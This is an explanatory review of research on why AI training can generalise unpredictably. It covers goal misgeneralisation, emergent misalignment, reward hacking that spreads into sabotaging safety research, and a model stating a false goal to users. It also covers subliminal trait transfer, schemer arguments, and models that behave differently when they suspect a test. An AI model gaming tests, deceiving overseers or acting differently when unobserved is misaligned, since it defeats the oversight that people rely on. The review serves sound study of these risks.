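- *p*_dev(τ), the probability of the path if it came from a program with no goal, averaged over such programs

An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it scores badly in the new setting and *p*_agt is larger than *p*_dev on average. An agent that walks into a wall and stays there would not meet this definition, because hardly any goal explains its path. The probabilities are usually too hard to compute, so Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a very small grid world.

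In a second game, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding trials where the red line was in the way. In a third game, they rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. These results look reasonable in hindsight, but a forecaster who knew the rewards would have had little reason to expect colour to matter more than shape.

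The CoinRun mistake was easy to correct. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But the researchers knew that the coin's position was the feature to vary. The levels already differed in many other ways, and that variety had not prevented the mistake.

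### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The users seemed to be beginners who might run the code without noticing the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named leading Nazis, and it sometimes gave bored users dangerous suggestions.

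The team published this in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. Evans discussed the rates in a podcast interview with Filan (2025). The retrained model gave misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time on a set of questions the team had fixed in advance, and 20 per cent of the time on a smaller set chosen because the effect was strong there. The original GPT-4o gave almost none in thousands of samples. The retrained model's other answers were mostly normal, so it might answer the same question with a guest list of Nazis on one run and with Gandhi and Martin Luther King on the next.

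The team trained other copies on slightly different data to find out what caused the change:

- With secure code in answer to almost the same requests, misaligned answers stayed at 1 or 2 per cent at most, which Evans thinks may be due to the model becoming a little more random.
- With insecure code that the user had asked for, to teach a class about security, the effect mostly disappeared.
- With examples of giving in to harmful requests, the model became willing to help with such requests but gave few misaligned answers to neutral questions.

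The effect therefore depended on both the flaws in the code and the user not having asked for them. Training several times on the same examples did not clearly increase the effect.

Before reporting that training a model on insecure code could make it misaligned, Evans's team surveyed AI researchers and safety researchers without telling them the result. Evans says that they did not expect it, and he knows of no earlier theory that predicted it. The poll was, in his words, a "little survey", so it gives only a rough idea of how badly experts forecast such things. The team itself found the effect by accident. It had asked a model trained on insecure code to rate its own alignment from 0 to 100, and the model gave itself a low score. Betley wondered whether the model really was misaligned and began asking it open-ended questions.

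The survey tested whether people could foresee a new kind of effect. Forecasting is easier once people know what to look for. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports a method that uses the training data to predict, well above chance, which known kinds of misalignment will appear.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Evans thinks that training changes the assistant's character. A model could learn to be kind and honest about everything except Python code, but the pretraining text contains hardly anyone like that and plenty of people who are malicious in general.

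A calculation with invented figures shows how this could work. Suppose that, before the extra training, the odds of a generally malicious character against a helpful one are 1 to 1,000, and the odds of a character who is malicious only about code are 1 to 1,000,000. The helpful character hides a flaw in 1 per cent of its code, and the malicious ones do so in 50 per cent. Each example of a hidden flaw multiplies the odds of both malicious characters by 50, so five examples multiply them by 50^5, or about 312 million. Both are now far more probable than the helpful character, but the generally malicious one is still a thousand times more probable than the one who is malicious only about code. More examples of insecure code cannot change that ratio, because the two characters write the same code.

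The calculation also explains why the character stays the same when the insecure code is for a class on security. A helpful assistant would also write insecure code if a user asked for it, so the example multiplies the odds by about 1. But the calculation doesn't explain why GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 6 per cent of the time. Training does not literally update odds. Evans suggests that once a model reliably writes insecure code, it learns little more from the examples, and that its old character survives in conversations unlike the training data.

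In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. Wrong advice in each subject caused broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train another model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. That model also became misaligned, although it was given only scores and no examples of bad advice. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

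They looked for that representation by breaking GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million components and checking which ones became more active after the bad training. One corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar with four open models, then searched a million web documents for the text most related to such components. They kept finding stories about villains and domination.

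### How reliable the effect is

Later studies report widely varying rates of emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, on 168 prompts from outside those subjects. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect in the original study was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. Evans suspects that weaker models don't understand why hiding a flaw from a beginner is wrong. If so, developers can't rely on tests of a small model to predict how the same data will affect a large one.

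Minor features of the data can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a handful of good examples cured a misaligned model almost at once. Most of this effect came from a difference in answer length between the two datasets, and the quick cure disappeared when the lengths were evened out. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven across questions.

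Even the link to malicious data is uncertain. *Position* (2026) describes models that learned unusual but harmless preferences. One model, trained on a set of aesthetic preferences, gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent responses, or 5.9 per cent. That is about the rate Betley and colleagues first found with insecure code. Evans considers it possible that a model that recommends terrible films has also taken on a slightly malicious character. Alternatively, any unusual training may make some models more erratic, and the scoring may count some of their erratic answers as misaligned.

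Attempts to remove the effect can hide it instead. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to suppress it in their tests. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when nine-tenths of the data was insecure code. But when they told it to write each answer as Python text, the rate was 25 per cent, and it was still 22 per cent when only a fifth of the data was insecure code.

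In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave them 4.3 per cent of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. By the calculation above, safe recipes for everything but fish are evidence against a generally malicious character, but they don't rule out one that is malicious only on maritime topics.

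### When cheating on tests spreads

Developers train commercial models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and some of those tasks have loopholes. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what happens when a model finds them.

Evans describes a study in which researchers gave a Claude model something close to their standard coding training. In some of the tasks, the model could get a high score without doing the work. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the model's instructions included hints about how to do this, so the study doesn't show how soon a model would discover such tricks on its own. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that had nothing to do with passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, and when the researchers let it work on a real code base for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research. When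 asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless.

The researchers largely prevented this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not become misaligned in other ways. This fits the calculation about characters, because a helpful assistant might well exploit a loophole if it had permission. The same actions and scores in training can therefore lead to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on a sentence or two of context.

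Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. A model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers. By the end of training, the runs that learned to cheat did so nearly 100 per cent of the time. They then measured misalignment on ten scales, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat scored worse than models trained on problems without loopholes, but those that had been told "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that never cheated.

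Other results on inoculation are less encouraging. Jose and Stastny mention an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made the wrong answers part of the job. The model later behaved well without the instruction. But when they gave it the instruction again and asked unrelated questions, 11.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned if it had learned from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, and 21.6 per cent if it had learned from another model's.

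Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before the risky training began. They generated about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests, and trained the model on them. This seemed to work, as the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates, and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The four training runs with the documents had average misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of those four runs getting the four highest scores would be 1 in 126.

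The model's answers about reward hacking were consistent and held up under pressure, but they were wrong about the direction of training's effect. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to forecast that effect by questioning the model first. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents did not break the model's existing association between cheating and being bad, and may even have strengthened it.

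Unintended misalignment has also appeared outside such experiments. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer dangerous questions, so that staff can measure what a model without safeguards could do. Evans says some of Anthropic's helpful-only models were somewhat misaligned, although the company had only meant to make them obedient.

### Data that looks harmless

A developer could prevent the effects of the insecure code by removing it from the training data, if she recognised its flaws. Filtering works less well when no single example is bad. Evans and colleagues trained a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. None mentioned Hitler or politics, and each would fit many people. The model began to call itself Adolf Hitler and express his political views. When these facts made up only 3 per cent of the data and had a distinctive format, the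 model took on this character only for questions in that format.

Researchers found a milder case by accident. They trained a model on about 200 bird names that were common in the nineteenth century but have since changed, and it began to behave as if it lived then. When asked about recent inventions, it mentioned the electric telegraph. This does not happen with every model, and nobody knows why.

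A careful reader could guess what the 90 facts have in common, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that contains no apparent hint of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls and had it continue thousands of sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers with a possible connection to owls and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time.

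The effect appears when the teacher and student start as copies of the same model, but training a Llama model on numbers from a GPT model did not make it prefer owls. Evans takes this as evidence that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls, because other models could probably detect one too.

A very simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the same list of weights **w** produces both numbers and opinions about owls. The model's output for a number prompt is **w**·**x**, and its score for owls is **w**·**y**, where **x** and **y** are fixed lists of numbers and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. To make the teacher, move the weights a little way η in the direction that raises the owl score, so that they become **w** + η**y**. Its output for the number prompt changes by η(**x**·**y**). Now take a student with the original weights **w** and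 train it for one small step, of size ε, to copy the teacher's number. Its weights change by εη(**x**·**y**)**x**, so its owl score changes by

εη(**x**·**y**)².

A square is never negative, so copying the numbers can only raise the student's liking for owls or leave it unchanged. If the student had started with different weights, its error on the numbers would also reflect that difference, and its liking for owls could rise or fall. Real networks are much more complicated, but the example shows how training can pass on a trait even when a reader could find no trace of it in the data.

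Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that researchers found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in one Qwen and one Gemma model. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Evans's team also saw the effect in tiny networks that recognise handwriting, a result that is harder to explain this way.

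The practical risk comes from *distillation*, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Evans describes a recent case at Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models tended to insist that the year could not be 2026. This habit passed from one Gemini model to another even though the developers had filtered out examples of it, so they could not tell from reading the data what it would teach the model. Because the two models had different starting weights, Evans thinks the habit came from some subtle meaning in the data that the filters missed.

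### What training usually produces

These experiments show that training can go wrong in unexpected ways, but they don't measure how often it does. Some writers try to work this out by counting possible goals. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of the argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw from it will probably be an X. Applied to training, the argument is that very few of the goals that would earn a high score in training would also lead to good behaviour everywhere else, so a trained system probably has one of the others.

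A more specific version of the argument concerns *schemers*, systems that behave well in training only to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to do this. Far fewer goals amount to behaving as the trainers intended, so under this argument a well-behaved system is more likely to be a schemer than to be sincere.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything general. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs in a thousand pictures, and we test it on a hundred new ones. There are 2^100 ways to label the new pictures, all compatible with a perfect record on the first thousand. Fewer than one in 10^16 of these labellings gets at least 90 of the new pictures right. If we went by counting, we would expect the network to do no better than chance, but trained networks regularly get more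 than 90 per cent right. Training strongly favours some solutions, so counting them is a poor guide to which one it will find. Thorstad objected to counting reward functions on similar grounds.

Defenders of the counting argument can answer that engineers had to work to make networks generalise well, and that nobody has yet done the same for goals. This is reasonable, but it no longer relies on counting. The dispute is then about what training favours, which people can investigate only by studying training.

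The *evolution analogy* is one piece of evidence. Evolution "trained" humans to leave as many descendants as possible, but Langosco and colleagues point out that people care more about things like food and love, which helped our ancestors have children and were easier to learn to want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the analogy to argue that AI systems trained by present methods will end up with preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that their case is more of an extended metaphor than an argument, and that it makes no testable predictions.

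The analogy with evolution shows, as CoinRun does, that a process which rewards one thing can produce an agent that wants another. But it is a poor guide to how often this will happen. Evolution selects genes, which influence behaviour only through a brain that then learns for itself, while training directly adjusts the network that acts. Evolution also had no step for checking whether people wanted descendants and changing their surroundings if they didn't. Developers can do this, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin, but only for differences they think of.

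Emergent misalignment is evidence against both the view that a model learns only what its developer teaches it and the view that training gives it random or alien goals. The models became like villains from human stories, which suggests that training tends to settle on characters already in the pretraining text. Evans currently guesses that a model does sophisticated things only through such a character, with no separate agent behind it. If he is right, a forecaster has far fewer possible goals to consider than the counting argument suggests, although these still include the goals of malicious characters.

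### Whether good character spreads too

If a little bad training can make a model broadly bad, a little good training might make it broadly good. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Evans for 80,000 Hours, calls this a "tantalising possibility". Wang and colleagues restored their models' good behaviour with 200 good examples, even when the examples were unrelated to the bad training, which is some evidence for it. But those models had been well behaved before the bad training, and returning to an old character may be easier than learning a new one.

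Training on a description does sometimes generalise as intended. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views. Models trained on these documents took on those views when they later learned to cheat. This experiment added a new association, whereas the failed inoculation had to replace an old one. Jose and Stastny also mention that Korbak and colleagues trained models on documents about well-behaved AI and found that the benefits often did not survive later training or carry over to more realistic tests. A company that trains a character first and then uses reinforcement learning on tasks with loopholes therefore can't assume that the character will last.

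The spread of a character can be surprisingly regular once somebody has measured it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users in one subject, and measured how often they did the same in others. Let *p* be the rate in the subject of the training and *q* the rate in another subject. They found that

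Φ⁻¹(*q*) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, for example, a model that gave unsafe advice 50 per cent of the time in medicine would do so 16 per cent of the time in the other subject. If the medical rate rose to 90 per cent, the other would rise to 36.

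Models that learned to flatter people about one subject, such as the law, flattered them at nearly the same rate about others, such as money. Unsafe advice spread less. Common ways of restraining training, such as LoRA, mostly reduced the behaviour on the trained subject and on other subjects together, without changing the relationship between the two rates. Changing only the last few layers of the network weakened that relationship, so a model could learn to give unsafe medical advice with less effect on its advice about home repairs.

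Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether a line fitted to four of the models could predict the fifth. On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the typical score was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. A developer could use such a line to predict rates for a new model if someone had already measured the same two subjects in other models. The prediction could still be poor if the new model differed from the others. After training on unsafe advice about extreme sports, a model called OLMo had a slope of 0.16 for medical advice, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

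## What observed behaviour reveals about behaviour in a new setting

A developer who sells an agent usually has a long record of what it did in training and in tests, but her customers have different files, staff and error messages. Researchers call this difference between the situations a system was trained or tested in and those it later meets *distribution shift*. Mukherjee and colleagues could forecast how flattery would spread from one subject to another because they had measured both subjects in other models. For many new settings nobody has such measurements, so the developer has only the record from training and tests.

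Bellot and colleagues worked out how much an observer can infer from an agent's observed behaviour if the agent is ideally competent. Even then, the observer often cannot rule out any action in a new setting.

### Two world models that fit the same record

Bellot and colleagues use *world model* to mean an agent's internal model of how its actions affect the world. This is a way to represent the agent's behaviour, and it does not imply that anyone could find such a model in the weights. An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its expectations about the effects of its actions there are correct. An *intervention* sets some feature of the world from outside, regardless of the value that feature would otherwise have had.

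In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to make as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels, again labelled 0 and 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, who differ in some hidden way, such as fitness:

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
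|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | no | yes |
| B | 0 | no | yes |
| C | 0 | yes | no |
| D | 1 | yes | yes |
| E | 0 | no | no |

An observer can't tell the kinds of patient apart and sees only how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs with each treatment. Treatment 1 cures three patients in five and treatment 0 cures two in five, so a grounded AI that gives every patient the same treatment chooses treatment 1.

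Now suppose that all the patients start taking a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to 1. Nothing changes for A and D, who had that level already. But the record contains no case of B, C or E at that level, so the AI's world model has to fill the gap, and it could do so in at least two ways:

- In one world model, treatment 0 now fails for B, C and E, while treatment 1 works for C and E. The AI expects a recovery rate of 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 1.
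- In the other, treatment 0 now works for B, C and E, while treatment 1 fails for all three. The AI expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 0.

Both world models fit everything the observer has seen. An AI with the second model would have given treatment 1 to every patient so far, but would switch as soon as the new drug arrived.

### How far the record narrows the forecast

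The observer can still put limits on the recovery rates the AI expects. With treatment 1, A and D recover, which contributes 0.4 to the rate. The other three kinds could add anything from 0 to 0.6, so the AI must expect a rate between 0.4 and 1. With treatment 0, only D is sure to recover, so the AI must expect a rate between 0.2 and 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues call the difference between the two expected rates the AI's *preference gap*. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is smallest when treatment 1 does as badly as the record allows and treatment 0 does as well as it allows:

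0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

The smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 is

0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

The observer could exclude treatment 0 only if the first number were above zero, which would mean that treatment 1 came out ahead in every world model that fits the record. She could exclude treatment 1 only if the second number were above zero. Both are negative, so she can exclude neither treatment, and the AI isn't even weakly predictable. She has learned something from the record, since both numbers would be −1 without it, but not enough to forecast the choice.

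The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *q* be the share of patients whose blood pressure was already 1, and assume that neither treatment affects blood pressure. Let *a*₁ be the share of all patients who had that blood pressure and recovered with treatment 1, and *a*₀ the same for treatment 0. The smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 is then

*a*₁ − *a*₀ − (1 − *q*).

The observer can be sure that the AI will not choose treatment 0 if the smallest possible gap is positive, which means that treatment 1's recorded advantage must be larger than the share of patients about whom she has no information. If 90 per cent of patients had blood pressure 1, and treatment 1 cured all of them while treatment 0 cured half, the smallest gap would be 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, so she could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues' first theorem covers this case and more complicated ones. It also shows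 that whenever the condition does not rule out an action, some world model that fits the record would make the AI choose it.

This condition is hard to meet because *a*₁ can't be larger than *q*, so the observer can exclude nothing unless more than half of the recorded cases already had the new value. Suppose that in 95 per cent of a developer's tests, the error message for a locked file named someone the agent could ask for access, but a customer's messages never name anyone. However well the agent behaved in the tests, the observer can't prove from them that it won't use a stray password at the customer's office.

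The developer can do better with records from several environments, as the second theorem shows. Suppose the customer will change both the error messages and the way the system logs each action. The developer has one replica with the new messages and another with the new logging, and the agent is grounded in both. From the first replica, she works out that the agent must value asking for access at 0.5 or more and using the password at 0.6 or less. From the second, she gets a minimum of 0.3 for asking and a maximum of 0.4 for the password (all four figures are invented). Neither replica is enough to rule out the password by itself, because in each the password could still be better by 0.1. But if she combines the higher minimum for asking, 0.5, with the lower maximum for the password, 0.4, asking is better by at least 0.1, and she can rule out the password.

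If the agent learns that something has changed but the nature of the change is unspecified, the record of its past behaviour doesn't help predict what it will do. The third theorem shows that every gap could then be as low as −1, whatever the agent did before, because the agent might expect the change to have any effect. An instruction such as "security works differently here", with no details, would create this situation.

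According to the fourth theorem, a little information about the new setting helps. Suppose a hospital wants to use the medical AI for older patients, 90 per cent of whom have blood pressure 1, compared with 40 per cent of the earlier patients. Nobody has tried either treatment on the older patients. For those with blood pressure 1, the smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 rises from −1 to about −0.55, while the smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 stays at −1, so neither treatment can be ruled out yet. The calculation is cautious, so an AI may be predictable even in cases where this theorem can't show it.

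### Mistaken goals and imperfect choices

In all these cases the observer knew what the AI was trying to maximise. But training can produce a proxy goal, as it did when the CoinRun agent learned to run right. Bellot and colleagues suppose that the medical AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the hospital's in at least 90 per cent of the cases the hospital counts as recoveries. By its own measure, the AI then expects at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 from treatment 1, and might expect as much as 1 from treatment 0. The smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and the smallest in favour of treatment 0 from −0.8 to −0.82.

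If the AI and the hospital agreed perfectly about recoveries, the −0.64 would rise only to −0.6. Most of the loss comes from the other patients, because the assumption doesn't rule out the AI counting some of the hospital's failures as successes. An agent with this kind of proxy goal might treat a renamed blank document as the contract. It is therefore more important for a developer to check whether the agent counts failures as successes than to check whether it values real successes.

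Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption of perfect choice by letting the agent overlook differences smaller than some amount λ. The observer can then exclude an action only if the smallest gap is above λ. A language model is even further from perfect choice. It draws its output at random, and Hägele and colleagues found that its errors on long tasks are widely scattered. The agent in the file store used the password in 15 of 1,000 identical runs, and a strict maximiser would vary in this way only if it valued two actions equally. An exclusion that depends on perfect choice therefore doesn't guarantee that a real agent will avoid the action.

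The negative results are more robust. If the observer allows for agents that sometimes make mistakes, more kinds of agent fit the record, so she can never rule out more actions than before. But these results cover only what she can prove in the worst case, when she knows nothing about which world models are likely. Training favours some solutions over others, as when a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and a developer may reasonably expect similar situations to produce similar behaviour. The theorems show that this expectation comes from the developer's assumptions about training, not from the record.

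### When the agent recognises a test

The feature that changes between tests and use may be the agent's own view of its situation. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. If the agent suspects a test in nearly all of the developer's runs but hardly ever at a customer's office, the developer has almost no record of how it behaves when it takes the task to be real. More runs of the same kind would not help the developer predict its behaviour at the office.

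For rates, some simple arithmetic shows how large the error can be. Suppose that the agent suspects a test in a share *h* of test runs and a share *f* of real tasks. It misuses passwords at a rate *s* when it suspects a test and *u* when it does not. If nothing else differs between tests and use, then

real rate − test rate = (*h* − *f*)(*u* − *s*).

Suppose an agent suspects a test in 60 per cent of test runs and 10 per cent of real tasks, and misuses passwords 0.5 per cent of the time when suspicious and 3 per cent of the time otherwise. The developer would measure a misuse rate of 1.5 per cent in tests, but the rate in real tasks would be 2.75 per cent. If suspicion didn't change the agent's behaviour, the two rates would be the same, however good the agent was at spotting tests. If suspicion made the agent behave worse, the tests would overstate the danger.

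### How well models spot tests

Most published measurements concern how often models recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It scored each model by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

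These scores come from models that were asked to look for tests, so they measure how well the models can recognise a test, not how often they think about it unprompted. The models may also be judging partly by writing style. Li and colleagues found that every model judged real conversations written by Claude models to be less test-like than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and that differences in which model wrote the conversation accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in the judgements.

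Developers can check the reasoning that a model writes before it acts for unprompted suspicion that it is being tested. How often this appears depends heavily on the setting, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had Astra complete the last step of each, with another AI model imitating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work, which several models had done. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, put Astra in six environments of its own and found such reasoning in 41.1 per cent of runs, or 50.6 per cent when Astra reasoned at maximum length. Astra seldom misbehaved in these environments, but Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence for or against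 Astra's alignment.

Evaluation awareness is rising in models from several companies. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Test results can therefore go out of date, since a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

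Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a lower limit on how often they recognise a test, because a model may recognise one without saying so. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this caveat about its own low counts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examines the internal activity of six open models. A simple classifier trained on each model's activity told test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at that model's best layer. This does not prove that the models use the difference, because the classifier may pick up features of the text that never affect the model's behaviour.

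More realistic replicas can't remove all of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to AI. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect a test when it gets such a task, even if every file and email looks real.

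### Whether suspicion changes what models do

Far fewer studies measure the other factor in the formula, the difference between *u* and *s*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not measuring it. Using interpretability tools, the company found that awareness of being tested had shaped some substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness had made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell in which direction to correct the audit's results.

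A direct way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is in a test is to tell it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this in an environment with a planted shortcut. Adding one sentence, which said the environment was part of a benchmark for agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. These figures come from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a developer who found that evaluation awareness had little effect on one version could not assume the same of the next.

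Researchers can also act inside the network to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of such an experiment. Suppressing the awareness modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Opus 4.6 may therefore behave somewhat worse when it believes a task is real. But Anthropic adds that asking "is this a test?" may simply be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, in which case it might ask the same question with real users. thezvi thinks this should not be hard to test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar finding, that models took more covert actions after researchers removed the reasoning about tests.

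Other studies find little effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" of more than 1 per cent, and work by Knecht and colleagues in which mentioning a test had limited influence on what models did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, in which detecting a test, acting differently because of it and responding to attempts at control were only weakly linked. A high detection score is therefore a reason to measure separately whether detection changes the model's behaviour.

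Models can also behave less cautiously in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real coding work. All six heeded the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their outputs mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use.

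The models' behaviour seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed they were being tested. Models respected the warning 61.3 per cent of the time when they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only roughly, so some of the difference may come from the cases. But the formula above is too simple if *s* depends on which test the model thinks it is taking.

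A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes alarming behaviour hard to interpret. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes pointed out real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence that it would attack real targets. But OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their limits. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks it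 is in a simulation is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real systems for simulated ones.

### Whether a developer can just ask

If the observer could ask the medical AI which treatment it would choose once everyone took the second drug, a truthful and accurate answer would settle what the record can't. Many safety assessments do roughly this, describing a situation to a language model and asking what it would do or which action is right. One question in TrustLLM, a well-known set, casts the model as a babysitter and offers two actions, exposing the child to something potentially lethal or keeping the child safe and entertained.

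Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers to questionnaires are a poor guide to what it does as an agent. Psychologists accept a questionnaire about extraversion only if people who score high on it also behave in a more extraverted way. For AI, an equivalent check would have to show that a model's answers match what it does in a harness with tools, and that its behaviour in some situations carries over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think many assessments rely on the first condition without checking it.

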